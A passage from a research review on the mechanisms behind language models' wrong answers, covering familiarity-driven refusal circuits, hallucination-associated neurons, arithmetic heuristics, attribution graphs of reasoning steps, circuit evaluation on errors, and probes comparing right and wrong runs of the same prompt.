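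The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model cannot supply the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but inactive for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features on the Karpathy question, the model eventually declined to answer that too. The name's familiarity had apparently been enough to switch off the refusal. The experiment does not show whether Haiku had stored the titles of Karpathy's real papers and failed to retrieve them.

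This account describes one natural hallucination in detail. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are among the successes. The stand-in reproduces the original model imperfectly. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how they arise.

Some interventions gave unexpected results. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

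### Steering within the natural range

Large interventions on a feature can show what it is able to do without showing what it normally does. Che and Li (2026) examined this problem in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* using the entity features from Gemma 2 2B, and they reproduced the original findings. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent.

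They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the value that steering reaches, which is beyond any they had observed in ordinary use, raised refusals by 12 points. To check that the test could detect effects within the natural range, they moved a separate refusal direction to a natural value, and refusals of instructions rose by 29 points.

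In a further test, they compared matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often. The researchers copied a feature's value from the unknown question into the known one and calculated:

share reproduced = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals

They also copied values the other way to see how much of the difference disappeared. Besides the two features, they tested a broader familiarity direction, the difference between the average hidden states for unknown and known names.

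| Representation | Share reproduced | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

A share of 0.12 corresponds to about three extra refusals per hundred questions, and none of the single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects. In Llama, the broader direction was almost enough to produce the natural difference in refusals, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other components carried the same information. Familiarity therefore influences refusal, but mostly not through the two features that first drew attention.

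Che and Li describe two other audits from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that best detects invented names can differ from the direction that controls refusal. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration.

### Refusal and invention in small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested whether steering along a refusal direction affects a model's knowledge as well as its willingness to answer. It used 30 wrong answers, 30 refusals and 30 correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B and shifted the hidden state once, just before the reply began.

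| Original reply | After a push towards refusal | After a push away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% begin like a refusal, but only 30% are refusals | 10% are refusals |
| Refusal | All are still refusals | 77% are wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 57% are still correct | 93% are still correct |

Most refusals became wrong answers when the model was pushed away from refusing, so it had not been withholding many correct answers. The push mainly affected the opening words. This model's refusals usually begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and forcing it to start with such an opening, without changing any hidden state, also turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to refuse and then answered anyway.

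Unlike in Haiku, refusal does not seem to be the default in Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training cutoff. When asked about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, it answered, often wrongly. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5 percent of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly. The paper suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default.

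Larger comparisons also show that models differ. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether models recognise people's names. Refusals generally became more common as recognition fell, but one group of models never refused and always produced a confident-looking biography.

The Qwen experiment also included a search for a feature characteristic of invented answers. Among 32,768 features, several were characteristic of refusals, but none was similarly characteristic of wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. The search could have missed such a feature, because the autoencoder accounted for only half of the variance in the hidden states. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to particular errors, such as substituting one number or entity for another. Both results could be right, because a feature that accompanies number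 errors need not be active in other falsehoods.

### Familiarity and truth

A familiarity signal depends on the question, not on whether the model's answer is correct. Familiarity and correctness often go together because models tend to know more about familiar subjects, but a model can also answer incorrectly about a familiar subject or correctly about an unfamiliar one.

| | The model can supply the fact | The model cannot supply the fact |
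|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer, as with Jordan's sport | Invention, as with Karpathy's paper |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless refusal or error | Refusal, as with Batkin's sport |

Che and Li found a natural example of the needless errors. They asked Gemma the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the common name into the question with the rare alias recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state evidently carried information that the model needed for recall, and the feature at most indicated that this information was present.

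By contrast, the error "Obama was born in Chicago" involves a highly familiar name, so a circuit that responds to familiarity should allow both this associated hallucination and the correct answer. On a test set full of obscure people, however, the same signal could distinguish right answers from wrong ones quite well, and researchers might mistake it for a truth signal.

Hidden states also carry information about whether a supplied text answers a question. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models passages and questions, some of which the passages did not answer. Models often invented answers to these unanswerable questions, yet a simple classifier could identify the questions from the hidden states. As in Hintsanen's experiment, the information is about whether the text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

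Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the earlier model Gemma 2B, that comes closer to a signal of correctness. With refusals excluded, its activation before the answer began separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Like other signals read before the answer begins, it may represent uncertainty about the question, but it cannot be an assessment of the particular answer.

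Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku's circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess, based on the name, about whether it is likely to know the answer. The Karpathy case fits the second possibility. This question is separate from whether models can accurately say that they don't know something.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward block, which responds to a stored pattern by adding its own vector to the hidden state. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining. For each neuron *j*, they measured its contribution at the tokens containing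 the answer:

contribution of *j* = length of the vector that *j* adds / length of the block's total output

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 and the block's total output has length 10, its contribution is 0.02. The researchers then trained a logistic classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from the answer tokens of correct responses and the other words in both kinds of response. A penalty on the size of the weights forced most of them to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights are called H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons.

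The neurons linked to hallucination made up between 0.001 and 0.035 percent of all neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On new trivia answers, classifiers using these neurons were right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. Results varied more on questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine. Accuracy was 97 percent for Llama-3.3-70B but 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, where a classifier using random neurons reached 51 percent.

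Gao and colleagues argue that these neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and tested whether the models accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model.

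The link to over-compliance is plausible but not well established. The paper's main text compares H-Neurons with random neurons for detection, but doesn't describe such a comparison for the compliance tests. The selection procedure also contrasts wrong answers with right ones, and the model complies with the request in both cases, so a neuron that simply promoted answering should be equally active in both. The explanation works only if neurons that promote answering are more active when the model has little relevant knowledge.

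To find out when the neurons arise, the researchers applied the same classifiers to the models' base versions, from before post-training. The classifiers performed above chance on all six models and three sets of questions. Post-training had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This is good evidence that the predictive signal originates in pretraining, though a signal can predict errors without causing them.

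### A second look at H-Neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection with two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. Detection largely replicated. In Gemma, nine neurons out of 348,160 predicted wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.811, and eight neurons reached 0.974 on BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions. On NQ-Open, a set of web search questions, the AUROC was only 0.628. Part of this performance may come from detecting refusals, which the researchers counted as incorrect answers.

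They also changed the neurons' activations and measured the accuracy of the models' answers.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons, as a control | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points on trivia and 0.9 points on BioASQ. Both drops were statistically significant, which Cavus and colleagues regard as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not with the control. Suppressing random neurons lowered trivia accuracy by 1.4 points, a difference of only about one point.

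The selection also did not identify a unique set of neurons. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected. Because of the penalty in the classifier, when two neurons carry nearly the same information, it can give all the weight to one and none to the other, and a small change in the data may reverse the choice. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, any two selections shared, on average, 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either.

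No neuron was selected on all three sets of questions. But a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, so the predictive information partly carries over. It seems to be spread across many correlated neurons, and each selection picks out a few of them. The study covers only two models from one family, so the degree of overlap could differ in other models.

### A gate and a generator

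Neurons could contribute to hallucinations in two ways. They could act as a gate, making the model more likely to answer whether or not it knows the fact. In that case, suppressing them should turn some answers into refusals, including some correct ones. Or they could generate falsehoods, by supplying wrong content or displacing the right content. Suppressing them should then leave correct answers unchanged and might correct some wrong ones.

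Cavus and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a generator. The drop fits a gate, because their scoring counts a correct answer that becomes a refusal as a new error. It also fits slight damage to the model's general abilities, which they did not test for. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

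A gate that controls whether the model answers explains the refusal experiments much better. When Haiku's "known answer" features were active on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, but these features held no information about which sport Batkin plays. The ImageNet paper probably came from the model's ordinary associations between Karpathy and deep learning. A misfiring gate can explain why a model answers when it should have declined, but the content of the answer has to come from recall or guessing.

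The *different components* reading therefore has some support as a description of how answering differs from declining, but much less as a description of how right answers differ from wrong ones, because both kinds of answer have passed the same gate.

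## Circuits behind correct and incorrect reasoning

A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to 226 − 68, so it has to compute it. Missing facts and misleading associations, which account for many wrong answers about people and places, therefore do not explain why a model gets this problem wrong. Researchers have traced in some detail how models do single calculations, and have traced more roughly how they carry out the steps of longer solutions.

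### Sums from a collection of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traced how four models do arithmetic, focusing mainly on Llama-3-8B, which represents any number up to 1,000 as one token. The researchers located the important components by patching in activations from problems with different answers. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and feed-forward blocks from about layer 16 onwards produce the result. This circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on problems it got right, and about 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to compute the answers.

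Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron computes the answer, but 158 scores highest because more patterns raise its score than raise the score of any other number. The scores below are invented, as are all the patterns except the 150 to 180 range.

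| Contribution to the score | 148 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

Now suppose the neurons for results between 140 and 160 respond weakly to this pair of numbers and add only 0.2. The total for 158 drops to 4.2, and the model answers 168. The same components produce both the right and the wrong answer, as in the invented Obama example.

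To test this account, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the heuristic, and by less on other sums. They then compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The sums the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain the errors. But the neurons' combined support for the correct result was a little weaker on these sums.

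That comparison is small, and it measures only the support for the correct number, so it cannot show what favoured the wrong number. It is also partly circular, like Yu and colleagues' comparison of late attention.

A model's hidden state can also contain information about the correct result when the model writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions, chosen so that it got about half wrong, and probed the hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, one probe recovered the first digit of the model's answer and another recovered the first digit of the correct sum, each more than 90 percent of the time. The probe for the correct digit must therefore have been right on roughly 80 percent or more of the model's errors. Most of the detectors they built from such probes were over 90 percent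 accurate at predicting whether the model would be wrong.

A probe could achieve this by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. At layer 5, however, probes read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy and still could not predict the sum well. Later layers might hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add, so this result does not fully rule out that probes do the addition. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the states contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probes learn to refine. This information need not include a separate marker of truth. If a model's heuristics support both 158 and 168, a probe can find evidence for both, and the model is already more likely to make an error when the support is nearly equal.

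A model may also compute the right result but fail to use it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied models that had to find errors in worked solutions. The models could always predict the correct result of the equation in the prompt, but they used different components to check the stated result. The middle layers, where they checked it, did not fully encode the computed result. When the researchers gave those layers the missing information, the models became much better at noticing errors that the solution repeated.

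### Graphs of right and wrong reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's computation has a different structure when it takes a wrong step in a longer solution than when it takes a right one. They compared attribution graphs, like those that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Haiku's refusals. The nodes in these graphs are input tokens, active features and candidate next words, and the weight of each arrow shows how strongly one node influences another.

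The method, circuit-based reasoning verification, has four steps:

1. Train a transcoder for each feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put it in the block's place. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what a block does to its input. Each one had 131,072 features, with at most 128 active at a time.
2. At the last token of each reasoning step, trace influence backwards from the likeliest next words, and keep the nodes and arrows that account for about 80 percent of it.
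3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and in which layers. One of these numbers is density, the share of possible arrows that exist. A graph with 5 nodes and 6 arrows has a density of 6/(5 × 4) = 0.30.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was right.

The steps came from the model's own solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A larger Llama model labeled each step as correct or incorrect, and for the Boolean and arithmetic tasks the label also had to match a program's. The researchers discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong steps.

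| Detector | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Best other method using hidden states | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Classifier on graphs | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Even on arithmetic, the classifier would be a poor error detector because errors were rare. When set to catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37 percent of the correct ones. Only 1.2 percent of steps were wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

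The classifier may have outperformed the probes partly because the probes were weak. Their input was an average over all the tokens in a step, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the tokens of the answer itself. On two of the three tasks, the linear probe did best at the layer that only encodes the input tokens.

The shape of the graphs may also contribute little of the signal. Leaving out the measures of shape lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.88. For word problems, a graph drawn before the step began worked as well as one drawn after it (both 0.70), so the classifier may partly be detecting that the model has reached a difficult point in the problem. In arithmetic, waiting for the step to finish raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92, so the graph apparently carries some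 evidence about the step itself.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The one trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.57 on word problems, and the one trained on word problems had 0.55 on arithmetic and 0.46 on Boolean expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. The graphs of correct steps may also differ so much between tasks that a new task produces values absent from the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic and word problems as the classifiers trained on one task, so the patterns do not conflict.

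When the researchers plotted the graph measurements in two dimensions, the incorrect steps fell within the same region as the correct ones. If a separate mechanism produced errors, one would expect the two groups to lie apart. Studies of other tasks have found clearer contrasts. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that graphs for answers based on retrieved documents are deeper, denser and more evenly spread when the answer is correct. *CodeCircuit* (2026) extracts similar measurements from a graph for each line of generated code.

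### Correcting an error by changing one feature

A classifier on graphs, like a probe, can detect a difference that doesn't contribute to the error, so Zhao and colleagues also changed individual features. Asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. Its final answer was 105 rather than 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero at that point, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

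In another case, amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the model's answer. The model had treated the leading minus sign in (-(5+(4*9))) as subtraction from −1, which gave −42. With the feature amplified, it multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These interventions show that the features affected the outcome in the two examples, which detection scores cannot show. They also suggest that a multiplication feature was too active in one error and not active enough in the other. The correct solution to both problems includes multiplication, so this fits the *different states* reading.

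Two chosen examples cannot show how often such repairs work, and the researchers describe no comparison with changes to other features. A last-layer feature also affects the choice of the next word almost directly, so suppressing a "multiply" feature where "add" is the obvious alternative may correct the step without revealing what led the model to multiply.

### Circuits that do not reproduce the model's errors

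If the same circuit produces a model's right and wrong answers, the isolated circuit should make the same mistakes as the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the right continuation is "Sara".

GPT-2 small has a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Some heads detect that "Courtney" occurs twice. Others, called inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. These later heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output. To test a circuit, researchers keep its heads running and replace the output of every other head with its average over similar prompts with three different names.

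GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the published circuit and three that automated methods found. All four agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of its correct choices, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer, as the published circuit did on about 85 percent of the model's errors.

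The rarity of errors, which made up about 1 percent of the examples the automated methods learned from, explains only part of the gap between their agreement on errors and on correct choices. Giving errors half of the total weight raised one method's agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but its agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. A gap also remained on science questions where 38 percent of the learning examples were errors.

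The researchers next searched for the missing parts by adding attention heads to the published circuit, each at specified positions in the prompt, and keeping the additions that reproduced more errors without much loss elsewhere. The final version, with 63 additions, reproduced 75.1 percent of the 225 errors in a set of 26,000 new prompts, compared with 14.2 percent for the original circuit. Agreement on correct choices fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors, and simply favouring the repeated name reproduced 20 percent.

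They traced how the additions changed the answer in the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced. Some of the added heads pass on information about the object, such as the bone. This changes the output of the inhibition heads, and the name movers then copy "Courtney". Transferring only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object information with that from the same prompt with "snack" as the object restored the correct name in 107. Other added heads alter the representation of the correct name early, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. That change alone was enough to produce 35 of the errors.

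### How general the gap is

Some of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from how close the decisions are. If a model gives the right answer a score of 10.0 and a wrong one 10.1, a circuit that shifts either score by 0.2 can reverse the choice. Errors tend to have small margins, so an approximate circuit may fail to reproduce them even if it contains all the important parts. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct choices that had similar margins.

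Comparing errors with correct choices made by similarly small margins shrank several gaps and reversed at least one. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0 percent of the model's correct choices overall, but with only 46.7 percent of the matched ones. It agreed with 54.9 percent of the matched errors. On the task with two names, the gap persisted for every circuit. The published circuit agreed with 94.9 percent of the matched correct choices and 14.8 percent of the errors.

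A circuit can reproduce a model's errors as well as its successes. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model must supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and it is wrong about 35 percent of the time. One automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its correct choices. But these figures depend on what replaces the rest of the model. When the researchers used replacement values optimised to preserve the model's output, the same circuit reproduced 60.0 percent of the errors and about 90 percent of the correct choices.

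This sensitivity is a problem for circuit research in general, because replacing the rest of a model changes the inputs that the remaining components receive. A companion study, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by four automated methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score reproduced the model's answers less well. A circuit's failure to reproduce an error may therefore partly reflect the artificial conditions of the test.

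### The same circuit with interference

The experiment with the two names suggests that errors come from the usual circuit, whose inhibition heads and name movers produce the wrong name when heads outside the circuit alter their inputs. Those outside heads are also active on prompts that the model gets right, but there their influence is usually too weak to change the answer or favors the correct name. Published circuits omit them because they aren't needed for a compact explanation of correct answers.

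*Failure by Interference* studies a different task, in which seven models have to close one to four nested parentheses in a line of code. CodeLlama-7B was right 96 percent of the time on average, yet one of its attention heads, taken alone, ranked the right token first in almost every case. The full model did worse because many less reliable components also contributed. Amplifying the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent. The same method raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on arithmetic by up to 20 points.

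The unreliable components that the paper calls "faulty mechanisms" can also help produce correct answers. Most of the components that did well did so for only one number of parentheses. In CodeLlama, 27 heads were accurate for one number, six for two numbers, and only one for all four. A head that always favours two closing parentheses is right when the code needs two but interferes when it needs three. Some feed-forward neurons raise the scores of the tokens for three and four parentheses together.

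Arithmetic heuristics have the same limitation, since a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 supports 168 as well as 158. This kind of interference is a normal part of how models compute. It only partly supports the *different components* reading, because nobody has found a component in these tasks that is active only when the model is wrong.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from small models and from tasks in which one token determines the answer. In a long solution, interference at one step changes the text that every later step builds on.

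### Correctness signals during long reasoning

Reasoning models write traces in which they reach an answer, question it and often try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the traces of six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model grade the answer in each piece. They then trained probes to predict whether the answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the piece. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Most other results were above 0.7, although the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.67 on logic puzzles.

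For that smaller model, a probe trained on school-level word problems scored 0.80 on harder mathematics and 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Part of the signal appeared well before the answer. On the harder mathematics problems, the probe was about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 79 percent accurate at the end.

The researchers also stopped the model as soon as the probe predicted with high confidence that an intermediate answer was correct, which cut token use by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy. They conclude that models encode correctness but fail to use this information. The reduction shows that the models often continued after reaching a right answer, but not that they made no use of the information, which might influence when a model writes "wait".

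A reader can see some of this information in the text, because a model that is going wrong may backtrack more. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) checked for such cues in two Qwen3 reasoning models working on hard mathematics. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Hidden states improved the prediction, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

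The researchers also investigated when a solution goes wrong. From many points in each failed trace, they had the model continue several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They treat an attempt as lost once this success rate falls to 0.1 or below and stays there. For example, if the rates at five successive points are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, the attempt is recoverable at the third point and lost by the fourth, perhaps because of a sign error in between.

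At the end of the trace, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden states rated 81 percent of the failed attempts that had become unrecoverable partway through as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47 percent of the failed attempts that had stayed recoverable throughout. After a decisive mistake, the model may continue consistently along the wrong path, and its hidden states then resemble those of a successful solution. But the resemblance is incomplete, since a probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained differently on the same hidden states tended to score the unrecoverable attempts lower than the recoverable ones. No single probe located the decisive step better than a simple rule based on the length of the trace.

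Failed reasoning may still contain information that could lead to the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on school-level word problems. The model was right 84.6 percent of the time when it reasoned in steps and 8.7 percent when told to answer directly. The researchers then copied single hidden states from the step-by-step solution into the direct attempt and let the model continue. The step-by-step solution had failed on roughly 200 problems, and for all but six of them, at least one copied state led to the right answer.

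That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers tried every token at about half of the layers and counted a single success as enough. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent still led to the right answer. Many successful states also caused the model to start reasoning in steps, so they may have helped more by prompting a second attempt than by supplying a solution. This would fit with the finding that states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (33.6 percent) than states from the last quarter (22.0 percent), where a solution should be most complete.

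The share of copied states that succeed is more informative. A randomly chosen correct solution had an 82 percent chance of scoring higher on this measure than a randomly chosen incorrect one. But differences in problem difficulty would produce the same pattern, since almost any prompt to reason might be enough to solve an easy problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this confound by comparing successful and unsuccessful states from the reasoning on a single question.

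## One question answered rightly and wrongly by the same model

A model sometimes answers the same prompt correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. The question's topic, its difficulty and the familiarity of its subject are the same in both runs, so they can't explain why only one answer is right. The hidden states are also identical until the model samples the first token. Repeated sampling of one prompt is therefore the best-controlled way to compare right and wrong answers. But once the sampled tokens differ, the two runs have different inputs, and later differences in hidden states may reflect only the different words.

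### Where the runs diverge

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) applied this design to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts, most of them meant to provoke errors, and sampled 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program searched each continuation for expected words and labeled it right, wrong or neither. For 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were right and at least two were wrong. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct "Naypyidaw" three times and with "Yangon", the former capital, 17 times.

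Only four of the 27 mixed prompts were plain factual ones like this. About three-quarters contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", or an invented name, such as "the Krasnov Effect". A correct continuation of the Amazon prompt rejects the premise. For most of the mixed prompts, the comparison is therefore closer to answering versus declining than to correct versus incorrect recall.

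To find out when the runs diverge, Akarlar averaged the next-token probabilities over the right runs (*P*) and over the wrong runs (*Q*) and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*). The divergence was necessarily zero before the first token was drawn, and it exceeded 0.5 just afterward for 23 of 25 prompts. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a true or false course almost immediately.

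But nearly any two different first tokens would produce such a jump. If one run begins with "Nay" and another with "Yang", their next tokens will almost certainly differ. Two correct runs that open with different words would diverge too, but Akarlar does not report that comparison.

### Copying states between right and wrong runs

Akarlar next tested whether the hidden states after the first draw determine the outcome. For eight of the mixed prompts, Akarlar copied one hidden state from a wrong run into a right run, or the reverse, and let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction. At the most effective layer, a state from a wrong run made 87.5 percent of right runs wrong. A state from a right run corrected at most 33.3 percent of wrong runs. Akarlar interprets hallucination as a stable condition that a model enters easily but has difficulty leaving.

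Whether 87.5 percent is high depends on how often these prompts lead to wrong answers anyway. When the model answered the eight prompts again without a patch, it was right only 10.4 percent of the time. That is a fair baseline for repairs, and the other two repair controls gave 12.5 percent. Akarlar compares the spoiling rate with the same 10.4 percent, but it should be compared with how often a right run turns wrong when the model restarts it from the same point, either without a patch or with a state from another right run. The paper has no such control.

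Its layer-by-layer results suggest that the control would have mattered. These are the average outcomes over all 28 layers.

| State copied | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a wrong run into a right run | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| From a right run into a wrong run | 16% | 67% | 17% |

On average, patched runs ended in a wrong answer equally often whether they had started right or wrong. The apparent asymmetry arises because Akarlar counts wrong answers in one direction and right answers in the other, and wrong answers are much more common on these prompts. The results look like what the model would produce if it answered each prompt again from scratch.

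Individual layers could still matter, but the samples are too small to tell. The patch that made 87.5 percent of correct runs go wrong in one of Akarlar's experiments did so in only 58.3 percent in another. The 33.3 percent repair rate is the highest from any of the 28 layers, and the difference between it and the rate for states copied from unrelated prompts is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056).

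### Signals before and after the first draw

Akarlar also trained a probe to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the state before the first draw, and its predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.776. The correlation mostly reflects the type of prompt. It disappeared among prompts with invented names (−0.05) and those with false premises (−0.20). Among the 14 factual prompts it was 0.45, which could be chance. Similarly, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states added little to predictions based on the question's category.

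Once sampling begins, hidden states can also reflect how a particular attempt is going. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared right and wrong attempts at the same logic puzzle, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. A probe scored the right attempt higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 percent using token probabilities and facts about the question.

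However, a simple classifier that used only the words did just as well, at 75 percent. In most pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, and the probe did no better than chance on the other pairs. The probe may therefore have detected signs of an early answer that were also visible in the text. The test was inconclusive on school-level word problems (53 percent) and on a closely related model (57 percent). Even the main result does not show that the hidden states hold information about correctness that the text lacks.

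### Errors despite knowledge

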